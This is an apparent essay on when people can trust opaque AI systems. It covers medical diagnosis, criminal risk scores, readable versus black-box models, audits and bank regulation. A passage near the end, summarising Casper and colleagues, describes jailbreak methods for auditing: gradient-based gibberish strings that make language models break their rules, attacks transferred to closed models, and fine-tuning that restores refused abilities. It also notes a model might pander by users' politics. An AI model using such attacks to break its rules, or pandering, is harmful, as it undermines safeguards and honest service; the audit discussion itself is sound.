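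He does not treat accuracy as enough either. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted criminals from other people by their faces. Its area under the ROC curve, also called the C statistic, was 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but the statistic measures ranking, not the share of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, which suggested that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

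Durán nevertheless denies that anyone would be justified in believing the network when it classifies a stranger as a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to anything researchers know about them. A strict reliabilist should find this puzzling, because a network that could classify strangers correctly most of the time would be reliable whether or not criminologists understood how. A simpler explanation is that the high score gave little evidence of how well the network would classify strangers. The photographs of the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to crime, and Durán himself doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied collection. On this reading, knowledge of crime matters because it gives people a reason to distrust the test.

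### Reliable for which inputs?

A system can be reliable for some inputs and not for others. Imagine a diagnostic program that is right about 95% of a hospital's patients. Nine patients in ten have one illness, and it is right about 99% of them. The rest have several illnesses, and it is right about only 59% of those, which still gives 95% overall:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

A hospital manager can truthfully call the program reliable overall, even though a doctor should not rely on it to treat a patient with diabetes, heart failure and an infection. Philosophers call this the generality problem, because the process behind a belief can count as reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly someone describes it.

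Durán acknowledges that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He reports that it did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. He also notes that IBM exaggerated many of its claims about the system. Hospitals in those two countries could not rely on its American reputation alone, even though the local doctors may have been wrong where they disagreed with it.

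Reliabilists can answer the generality problem by always stating the range of inputs that a claim of reliability covers, as London does when he compares a program's approved tasks with a drug's approved uses. They still have to choose the range, and an average over too broad a range will hide the failures. Choosing well requires some idea of which differences between patients affect the program's performance. Testing groups of patients separately can reveal these differences if people think of the right groups, and inspecting the program can suggest groups that nobody had thought of. A related problem is that Durán does not say how to weigh his indicators when they conflict, such as when a system tests well but does not reflect accepted biology.

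Another way to deal with the range of cases is to test all the available ones. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms responds to Casper and colleagues' argument that testers without inside access must guess which unusual inputs to try. The auditor says that real audits use all the historical data available, and so examine how a system treated actual people. If it treated black patients worse than white patients, the auditor argues, the audit only needs to show that. The auditor would leave finding the cause to engineers, because an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find some.

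This is a strong defence of auditing systems already in use. It helps less with new ones, because the system will have made mistakes on real people before there is a history to examine. Such an audit also requires records of what happened to those people, which companies or regulators have to provide, since someone with only black-box access would not have them. The records can mislead, as in Liu and Yang's simulation of unrecorded deaths at home.

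### Shen's trust contracts

Shen makes a bolder claim than London or Durán, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in an AI system, while being able to run the system at will is both. His argument depends on his definitions. A trust contract states what someone is trusting the system to do by specifying the kinds of inputs it will receive, the measurements people will make of its behaviour, and the results that count as success. For the stroke program, the inputs might be the patients one hospital will admit next year. The measurements might be the C statistic and the average gap between predicted and actual risk, and success might require a C statistic of at least 0.78 and a gap of at most two percentage points.

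A behaviour certificate is a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about how the system behaves. The trustworthiness of the system under the contract is then a probability:

P(the system succeeds under the contract | the behaviour certificates)

Shen also defines four levels of access. At level 0, people do not know that the system exists, and at level 1 they know but have limited ability to run it. At level 2 they can run it on whatever they like. At level 3 they can also see what it has learned and how it makes its decisions.

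The claim that level 2 is sufficient follows almost directly from these definitions. A contract concerns only behaviour, so someone who can produce any of the system's behaviours at will can, in principle, measure whether the system meets the contract. In practice, that person also needs the inputs and the right answers. A hospital can run the stroke program on an invented patient, but it cannot learn from the program whether such a patient would have died. It also has no data on next year's patients, so it has to use other patients and judge how similar the new ones will be. Shen describes developers who misjudged this similarity when they concluded that medical models that did well at one hospital would do well at another. He grants that evaluating a system at level 2 can take enormous effort. His result therefore means that a tester could find any failure, just as the tester of the date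 program could have typed in 2030 at any time, but a tester with a limited budget may still miss the failures that matter.

Shen's idea of a black box is also broader than usual. He lets people at level 2 use behaviour certificates that come from how developers designed and trained a system, which someone with ordinary black-box access could not get. For example, a mathematical argument about a network's architecture can prove that changing the order of its inputs will never change its output. Like Durán, Shen rejects only part of what other people mean by inspection, namely the demand to understand what a trained model has learned.

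The claim that running a system is necessary is weaker, and he states it more carefully in his argument than in his title. He accepts that engineers can trust a simple program, such as the ten-line loan program, just by reading it. For complicated programs, he quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." He compares reading without running to approving a drug on theory alone, as London might. But his own examples show that the person who trusts a system need not be the one who runs it. People who bet on a chess player can't choose which games she plays, so they rely on records of her past games. For complicated systems, it is more accurate to say that somebody must have observed the outputs under suitable conditions.

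Shen also lists some substantial advantages of interpretability. It can reveal problems even when there is little or no test data, and it can alert people to unfairness before they have settled on a definition of fairness to test. It is particularly good at finding weaknesses. For example, once developers know that a network relies on spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, they can predict that it will miss chocolate sauce in a jar. Showing that a model works is harder, because a model can have learned dozens of sensible things and still fail. He therefore thinks inspection can lower trust more easily than justify it.

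Transparency may also lead people to trust a model too much. Shen reports research in which people relied more on transparent models than on opaque ones, even when the transparent models performed worse, and were less able to correct the transparent models' mistakes. If the same happens with doctors, a hospital that chose a model for its transparency could end up with worse decisions than if it had chosen an equally accurate opaque one.

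### A test on 304 difficult cases

Recent evidence from the outputs of medical AI can look overwhelming. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking for information and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

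A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), explains that in MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, the second chooses up to three tests per round, and the third argues against the emerging diagnosis. The other two track costs and check the work. In one case from the study, a patient had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth. The language model GPT-5, used without the five roles, pursued nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO picked out the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake and ordered a vitamin C test for scurvy, which confirmed the diagnosis.

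The gap between 83% and 36% is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of the 304 cases. How much reliance it justifies depends on how closely a proposed use resembles the test. Every case in the journal has a definite diagnosis, usually an uncommon one, while many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them. A doctor who suspected scurvy in everyone with sore gums would do well on a collection of scurvy cases and badly in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases partly address this concern, but a simulated patient cannot forget a symptom or refuse a test.

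The doctors in the comparison also worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send a baffling patient to specialists. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. The study is therefore not yet the comparison with ordinary care that London asks for, and it did not measure whether any patient's health improved. A hospital would also want to know whether the published cases were in the language model's training data. Its developers might be able to answer that from their records, or they could test the model on cases published after its training ended.

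These results give a doctor with a puzzling patient good reason to ask MAI-DxO for ideas, but they do not justify letting it treat patients by itself. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. The study should show whether the system remains accurate when patients describe their own symptoms, but comparing diagnoses will not be enough to show that patients do better.

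### Answers that people can check one at a time

The doctor treating the patient with scurvy would not have needed to trust MAI-DxO, because a blood test could confirm or rule out scurvy once the system had suggested it. When an answer is much easier to check than to find, people can act on it without knowing whether the system that produced it is generally reliable.

The clearest examples come from mathematics. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial varies much, flipping some single bit must change it noticeably. An ordinary computer can therefore keep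 reading the most influential bit until the quantum computer's answer is nearly certain. So for most random strings, the quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The company then had it checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the conjecture, wrote about the result before he had understood it. His *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) gives two reasons for believing it, neither of which concerns how the model works or how often it is right: Lean accepted the proof, and human experts had checked and understood it.

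The mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had already attempted the same problem in 2019, when they released a 19-page proof. Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, called it approachable and clear, but said he had not yet studied it carefully. The proof turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians knew far more about how Keller and Klein reason than anyone knows about how Anthropic's model works internally, but that did not make their proof more dependable than one a computer had checked line by line.

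The case also limits Shen's claim that people must be able to run a system to trust it. Most mathematicians cannot run a non-public model and do not need to. Shen could fairly reply that they trust the proof rather than the model, since one correct proof is little evidence of what the model will do next.

Anyone who relies on a checked answer also relies on the checker. Someone has to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's code has to be right too, and its developers have kept the part that checks proofs small so that people can examine it. Inspection is still useful, but people inspect a short statement and a small program instead of a huge neural network.

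Tasks differ in how easily people can check a system's outputs. If a system says that the factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97, anyone can multiply them. A school can check that a proposed timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Often only some of a system's claims are easy to check. A driver can add up the length of a suggested route, but can't easily confirm that no shorter one exists. A programmer can reproduce a bug that the system finds, but has nothing to reproduce if it reports that there are none. Checking can also be slow and expensive, as when researchers had to give baricitinib to patients to confirm that it helped them.

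Even waiting for a patient's outcome does not show whether the stroke program's prediction for that patient was accurate. If it gives a patient a 30% risk of death or dependence and she dies, the prediction may still have been accurate, because three in ten such patients would be expected to have a bad outcome. The hospital can check the 30% figure only by following many patients who received it.

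## The case for using only models people can read

London's warning about missed tumours matters only if the readable program is less accurate. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is much rarer than most people assume. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to read instead of opaque models with explanations attached. Her reasons were that the explanations misrepresent the models and that readable models are often just as accurate.

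Rudin gives no single definition of a readable model, because what people can follow varies by field. For tables of facts about people, she usually means a model with few parts, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. One of her examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

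A program called CORELS found these three rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least one training case in 100. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

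### Explanations that imitate a model

Engineers often explain an opaque model by training a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin points out that the imitation cannot be perfect, because then nobody would need the original. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant scored by the original cannot tell whether his case is one of them.

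Even an imitation that always gave the same answers as the original model might use different variables to reach them. The news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest, depended on race. Its journalists had fitted a linear formula to the scores, and the formula gave weight to race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so Rudin thinks the formula could have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it.

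Another common kind of explanation is a map highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains why the network assigned one label rather than the other. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still warns that SHAP and LIME, two popular ways of measuring how much each input contributed to a prediction, may not reflect how the model produced it.

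Rudin's argument about imitation proves less than she suggests, because a statement about a model can be true without copying the model. For example, "This network never gave a lower risk to the older of two otherwise identical test patients" can be exactly right even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Rudin accepts that such summaries are useful but objects to calling them explanations. Her more worrying point is that users usually can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Researchers who study a network's own activations hope to do better than imitation.

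### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin reports that the three rules above are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of those with three answers. The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret model, but it is weak evidence about complicated models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it.

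Her experience with New York's electricity grid is better evidence. When she helped predict failures there, the algorithms she tried performed within 1% of each other on any fixed set of data. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

Later comparisons are less favourable to her. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 datasets that represent real prediction tasks, chosen from 1,053. It rates methods the way chess players are rated, so a method with a 400-point lead wins about ten comparisons out of eleven. The table gives some results from November 2026, as listed in *TabAbax* (2026). The last column compares each method's error with that of the best method on the same dataset.

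| Method | Can people read it? | Rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a neural network | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost, a sum of many decision trees | No | 1,389 | 17% |
| XGBoost, a sum of many decision trees | No | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Yes | 949 | 35% |

An explainable boosting machine fits a curve to each input and a surface to some pairs of inputs, then adds up the values. It performs worse than CatBoost in nearly three comparisons out of four, but usually not by much. So until recently, Rudin's second premise was roughly right for this kind of data, provided developers used a good readable method. The neural networks that now rank highest outperform it by a much wider margin. If a readable model had a C statistic of 0.85, cutting its error by 21%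 would raise that to about 0.88, which could matter a great deal to patients.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2026) as strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. But Kruschel and colleagues first released their results in 2024, and the networks that now lead the TabArena benchmark were not yet in it when it opened in 2025.

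Billa and colleagues compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and they found no reliable way to tell in advance which would suit a dataset. Developers therefore have to try several. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost, which is not readable, scored 0.974 out of 1. Among readable methods, logistic regression scored 0.358 and a decision tree scored 0.932. A developer who had tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much worse a readable model had to perform.

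TabArena also leaves out data in which conditions change between training and use, where simple models sometimes do better. Suppose a flexible model learns a straight-line pattern that holds everywhere, plus some curves that fit the hospital where it was trained. At another hospital, only a fraction *a* of the curved part still holds. The flexible model's extra squared error there is proportional to (1 − *a*)², while that of a linear model that ignores the curves is proportional to *a*². The linear model is therefore more accurate if *a* is less than one half. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. They add that a linear model does not have this advantage when the pattern that fails is itself linear, as happened with asthma and pneumonia.

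### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia network that London discussed came from a large American project in the mid-1990s to help hospitals decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. On one dataset, the project's neural networks had a C statistic of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The researchers discovered the asthma problem through a different program, which learned readable rules from the same data. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, both because of the intensive care asthmatics received and because asthmatics notice trouble with their breathing early and seek help sooner.

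The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one number.

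Testing the network on patients held out of its training data would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care as the others. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the held-out records, and a model that predicts 20% will look badly wrong. The model that could kill people therefore scores better, and testing on more patients from the same hospitals would only make the result look more certain. Caruana notes that 5% would be the right answer for an insurer setting aside money for claims. The prediction becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets intensive care, because the 5% rate depends on patients getting that care.

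Twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used an additive model, a close relative of the explainable boosting machine:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The model has one term for each of 46 facts about the patient and ten terms for pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each term as a graph. The graph for age rises from −0.27 for patients under 50 to +0.35 at 86, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. The model's C statistic was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method.

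The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, two patterns the rule-learning program had missed. Another graph showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal rates as zero. If another hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would have no training data in that range on which to base its prediction.

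Doctors can repair the model by flattening the asthma graph or redrawing it. They cannot determine from the data how high to draw it, and the repaired model will probably do worse on held-out patients. Caruana warns against deleting asthma from the data instead, because a model might then recover part of the pattern from related facts, such as wheezing.

Finding all such patterns by querying the neural network would have been harder, because the effect of one fact can depend on the other 45. The researchers would have had to change each of the 46 facts in turn for many kinds of patient. The additive model consists entirely of its 56 graphs, so someone who has studied them all has seen everything it does. Even so, doctors were needed to recognise that the asthma graph was dangerous.

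This advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they looked at only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk, rather than trying to examine the whole model.

### Equally accurate models that work differently

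Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields because many different models may fit a limited set of data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, if borrowers with large debts have usually also missed payments, a model that refuses people with large debts could be right as often as one that refuses people who have missed payments. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one.

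She presents this as a plausible argument, not a proof. The argument also depends on how close to the best a model's performance must be to count as good. When an opaque model performs far better than the others, as on some of TabArena's datasets, there may be no readable model that performs nearly as well.

The same effect weakens the case for trusting test scores. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes an experiment in which D'Amour and colleagues trained several versions of the same neural networks, including ones for medical images and clinical risk. The versions usually differed only in their random starting weights. They did almost equally well on ordinary tests, but their results varied much more, sometimes ten times as much, on harder tests such as blurred images or scans from a different camera. A hospital uses only one of these versions, and it cannot tell from the ordinary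 test score how well that version would do on the harder tests.

But the effect also limits what people can learn by reading a model. Breiman used it to argue against drawing conclusions about the world from a simple model that fits well, because another simple model might fit equally well and suggest a different explanation. A bank that reads the model based on debt learns how that model decides, but not whether debt causes people to default. Reading one model also doesn't reliably show what another has learned. The asthma pattern was strong enough that Caruana's team had good reason to suspect the neural network had learned it, but they could not have inferred the same about a weak pattern.

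### Do people use a model better when they can read it?

Rudin and Caruana are mostly concerned with experts who examine a model before anyone uses it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied people making decisions with a model's help. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and fixed their hypotheses in advance.

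In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in Manhattan. About a fifth of them worked without a model. The others saw predictions from a linear formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment and was either visible or hidden. The visible formula showed, for example, that each bathroom added $350,000. All four versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

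People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people whose eight-fact formula was hidden. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

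The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when they got no warning, but the difference was not significant when they got one.

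Shen worried that transparency makes people trust models too much, and these results partly support him. Seeing the formula made people follow the model more when it was badly wrong, though not in general. The participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 for pricing apartments, so doctors might behave differently with a model they use every day. Reading the formula also helped the researchers, who saw that it overvalued bathrooms and so knew which apartments it would misprice.

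A model's simple form does not guarantee that people will understand it, either. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on real policy decisions in which models designed to be readable were not inherently easier to explain. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied the use of models to estimate the cost of new products. They propose that people care more about explanations, relative to accuracy, when a task is more uncertain, because they want to work with the model instead of just receiving its answer. But people may prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions.

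### Tasks that no readable model can do

Rudin suggests a law that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker law that would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker law looks more useful now that the best opaque models are becoming more accurate than readable ones, because a hospital could see how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model and decide whether to accept that loss in order to be able to find errors like the asthma one.

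Neither law would have much effect on large language models. Nobody has built a readable model that can discuss a patient's symptoms, summarise a contract or write a program, so companies have no equally good alternative to use or report. In 2018 Rudin wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but allowed that one might exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later statement of the position, asks for readable models in high-stakes decisions "if possible". It also dismisses the supposed choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one, because the choice disappears once someone builds a robot surgeon that people can understand. Patients who need surgery before then would still have to choose between the two.

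A government could be stricter and bar language models from some roles, such as sentencing, even if they were more accurate than every readable model. It would then have to justify the lost accuracy, a justification that Rudin's second premise was meant to make unnecessary.

Some tasks can be divided between opaque and readable models. Rudin accepts that opaque models can help people develop readable ones, and a language model could also supply a readable model with its inputs. It might extract the 46 facts that the pneumonia model needs from a doctor's notes, and a nurse could check them against the notes. This works when people know in advance which facts matter. In the scurvy case that MAI-DxO solved, one decisive clue was that the patient ate little fruit, a fact that few hospitals would have thought to ask for on a form.

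## The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

A hospital that wants a language model to question patients can only buy one whose inner workings are opaque, so it has to decide how much evidence about the model to require. Some philosophers, computer scientists and regulators think it should require evidence of both how the model works and how well it performs. They disagree about what kind of inspection is useful and when evidence from outputs is no longer enough.

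### More evidence when errors cost more

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan compares two neural networks that classify photographs. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles, and did so better than dermatologists on new images. The other guesses from a person's face whether they are gay or straight. Its developers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, hoped it would support a theory that hormones influence sexual orientation. The two teams used roughly the same method and the networks are about equally opaque, but Sullivan thinks scientists can learn more from the melanoma network.

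She divides the problem of opacity in two. The external problem is whether the patterns a network uses correspond to real connections in the world. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, whereas the supposed link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Looking inside the networks would not settle whether either connection is real, so researchers need independent evidence about moles and faces.

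The internal problem is whether people have correctly identified the patterns the network uses. Modellers deliberately put the relationships into a traditional scientific model, but researchers have to extract them from a neural network afterwards and may get them wrong. When researchers mapped the parts of each photograph that most influenced Wang and Kosinski's network, they found that it relied heavily on makeup and hairstyle, which made it poor evidence for a theory about the shape of faces.

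Sullivan argues that higher stakes demand more evidence on both problems. She draws on inductive risk, the idea that the more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence we should want before accepting a claim. People have used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics. She therefore asks for more independent evidence about the sexual orientation network, and a more detailed account of how it works, than she would for a network that reads handwritten numbers.

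She limits this argument to explaining and understanding the world, and sets aside the question of when to use a model. It does not automatically apply to reliance. Suppose that relying on a system brings a benefit B if it works as intended and a cost C if it does not, and that p is the probability that it does. Relying on it is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

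p has to be above 50% if the cost and benefit are equal, and above 99% if the cost is 99 times the benefit. Higher stakes therefore require stronger evidence, but the formula does not specify which kind, so London could ask for a larger trial.

Inspection becomes important when more tests of the same kind cannot raise p far enough, as with the date program that failed from 2030. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a network relies on hairstyles instead of faces, and that it would do equally well on the available photographs either way. Then testing on those photographs cannot raise p above 90%. That might be enough for a harmless use, but for one that requires 99%, the researchers would have to find out what the network relies on by inspecting it or by devising a new test, such as photographing the same people with different hair.

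### Records of how people built a system

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Kroll (2018) argues that people who complain about opaque algorithms are looking for understanding in the wrong place. Somebody decided the system was fit for its purpose and had reasons, good or bad. Reviewers can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they checked that the system meets the requirements.

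Kroll uses aviation as a model. Engineers designing an aircraft might start from the rule that moving a control in the cockpit must always move the matching surface on the wing. They might then require several motors for each surface, so that the others can take over if one fails. A reviewer can check whether the design follows from the rule and whether test results show that the aircraft meets it. In safety-critical fields, developers collect this evidence in an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert.

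Kroll considers disclosure of source code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. Code does not record why people made their choices, and there are mathematical limits to what analysing a program can establish. Other records may answer a reviewer's question instead. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could borrow them. A reviewer who learned from the design documents that the model considers clothing could reject it without reading the code.

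Kroll also wants reviewers to measure results, and COMPAS, which scores people's risk of rearrest, shows why. ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll notes that this follows mathematically when arrest rates differ between the groups and the program is designed so that a score means the same risk for everyone.

For example, suppose that in each of two groups, police rearrest 60% of the people rated high risk and 30% of those rated low risk. In the first group of 1,000 people, the program rates 600 as high risk. Police do not rearrest 240 of them or 280 of the 400 rated low risk, so 240 of the 520 people not rearrested, or 46%, had been rated high risk. In the second group, which has fewer rearrests, the program rates 300 of 1,000 people as high risk, and 120 of the 610 people not rearrested, or 20%, had been rated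 high risk. A court can find this difference by measuring results. If it also knows the design requirement, it can see why the difference arises, and that evening out the errors would make the same score mean different risks for different groups.

Kroll concedes that design records generally do not reach the people who need them, and that developers commonly keep poor ones. He calls this a choice by developers, and sometimes malpractice. That criticism may be fair, but it does not help a hospital that has no records.

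Records are also less informative about learned models. Complete records of the pneumonia network would have described its purpose, data and scores, but not what it had learned about asthma, because its designers did not know. Kroll could reply that a good reviewer would have asked whether predicting deaths under the usual care was the right problem, but that question alone would not have revealed which patients were in danger. Records leave out even more about large language models, whose developers choose the training methods and data but not each thing the model learns to do.

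### What auditors can do with more access

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have both the developer's records and white-box access. One reason is that auditors can use the weights to calculate a gradient, which is a list of how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. An auditor with only black-box access could estimate the gradient by changing each number in turn, which would take over 150,000 queries. An auditor with the weights can calculate the whole gradient in about the time it takes to run the network a few times, then make the small changes most likely to cause a mistake, and repeat until the network fails. There are quicker black-box methods, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

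Black-box attacks work better on language models, because people are good at writing prompts that trick them. But white-box methods find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try and that make a model break its rules. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, were developed on models with public weights.

White-box access also lets auditors train a model further. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying abilities often remain, and training on a small number of examples can make them accessible again. This matters if customers will be able to train the model themselves, or if someone might steal the weights.

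Both techniques use the model's weights to get better evidence from its outputs. They show what a model can be made to do without explaining how it does it, so London and Shen could welcome them without changing their views on explanation.

Casper and colleagues also give an example of direct inspection. An auditor might want to know whether a language model panders to users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. Queries can only provide examples of the model pandering or not. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a second program to guess from them whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no program could tell, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. But the test will rarely give this reassuring result, because a capable model's activations will almost certainly reflect what the user said about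 their politics. The model may still ignore that information when it answers, so a correct guess doesn't show that it panders, and a

 failed guess may only mean that the second program wasn't good enough.

Other discoveries require access to the developer's materials. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Querying a model would not have listed what was in its training data. Auditors who know which tests a developer has already run can focus on others. If they learn that the people who rated a model's answers during training were not representative of its users, they know which biases to look for.

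Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not compare auditors with different levels of access, so a regulator cannot learn from their paper how many more faults deeper access would reveal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Internal evidence can be harder to interpret. For example, auditors can make a model fail by altering its activations directly, but that failure matters to users only if some input could also cause it.

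### Banks and employers

American regulators have long asked banks for both kinds of evidence. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, told banks to check whether a model's design and assumptions made sense ("conceptual soundness") and to compare the model's predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 and kept both checks.

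Inspecting a system and observing its outputs can each find problems that the other misses. A model built to predict mortgage defaults while house prices were rising might make excellent predictions for those years, but someone examining its assumptions would ask what happens when prices fall. Another model might rest on sensible assumptions and still predict half as many defaults as occur, which the bank would discover by counting them.

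In the new guidance, the regulators are flexible about what counts as checking conceptual soundness. They accept that, for some models, examining the theory may be less practical than using measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models. Comparing two models' predictions is output evidence, so a bank could do part of this check without learning how its model works. The regulators also acknowledge that companies selling models to banks may withhold the code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to develop an understanding of the design. Like Sullivan, they want more rigorous checks when more depends on the model.

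The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. For now, a bank's traditional credit model therefore gets closer attention under the guidance than a chatbot that advises its customers. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative AI and AI agents, according to KPMG (2026).

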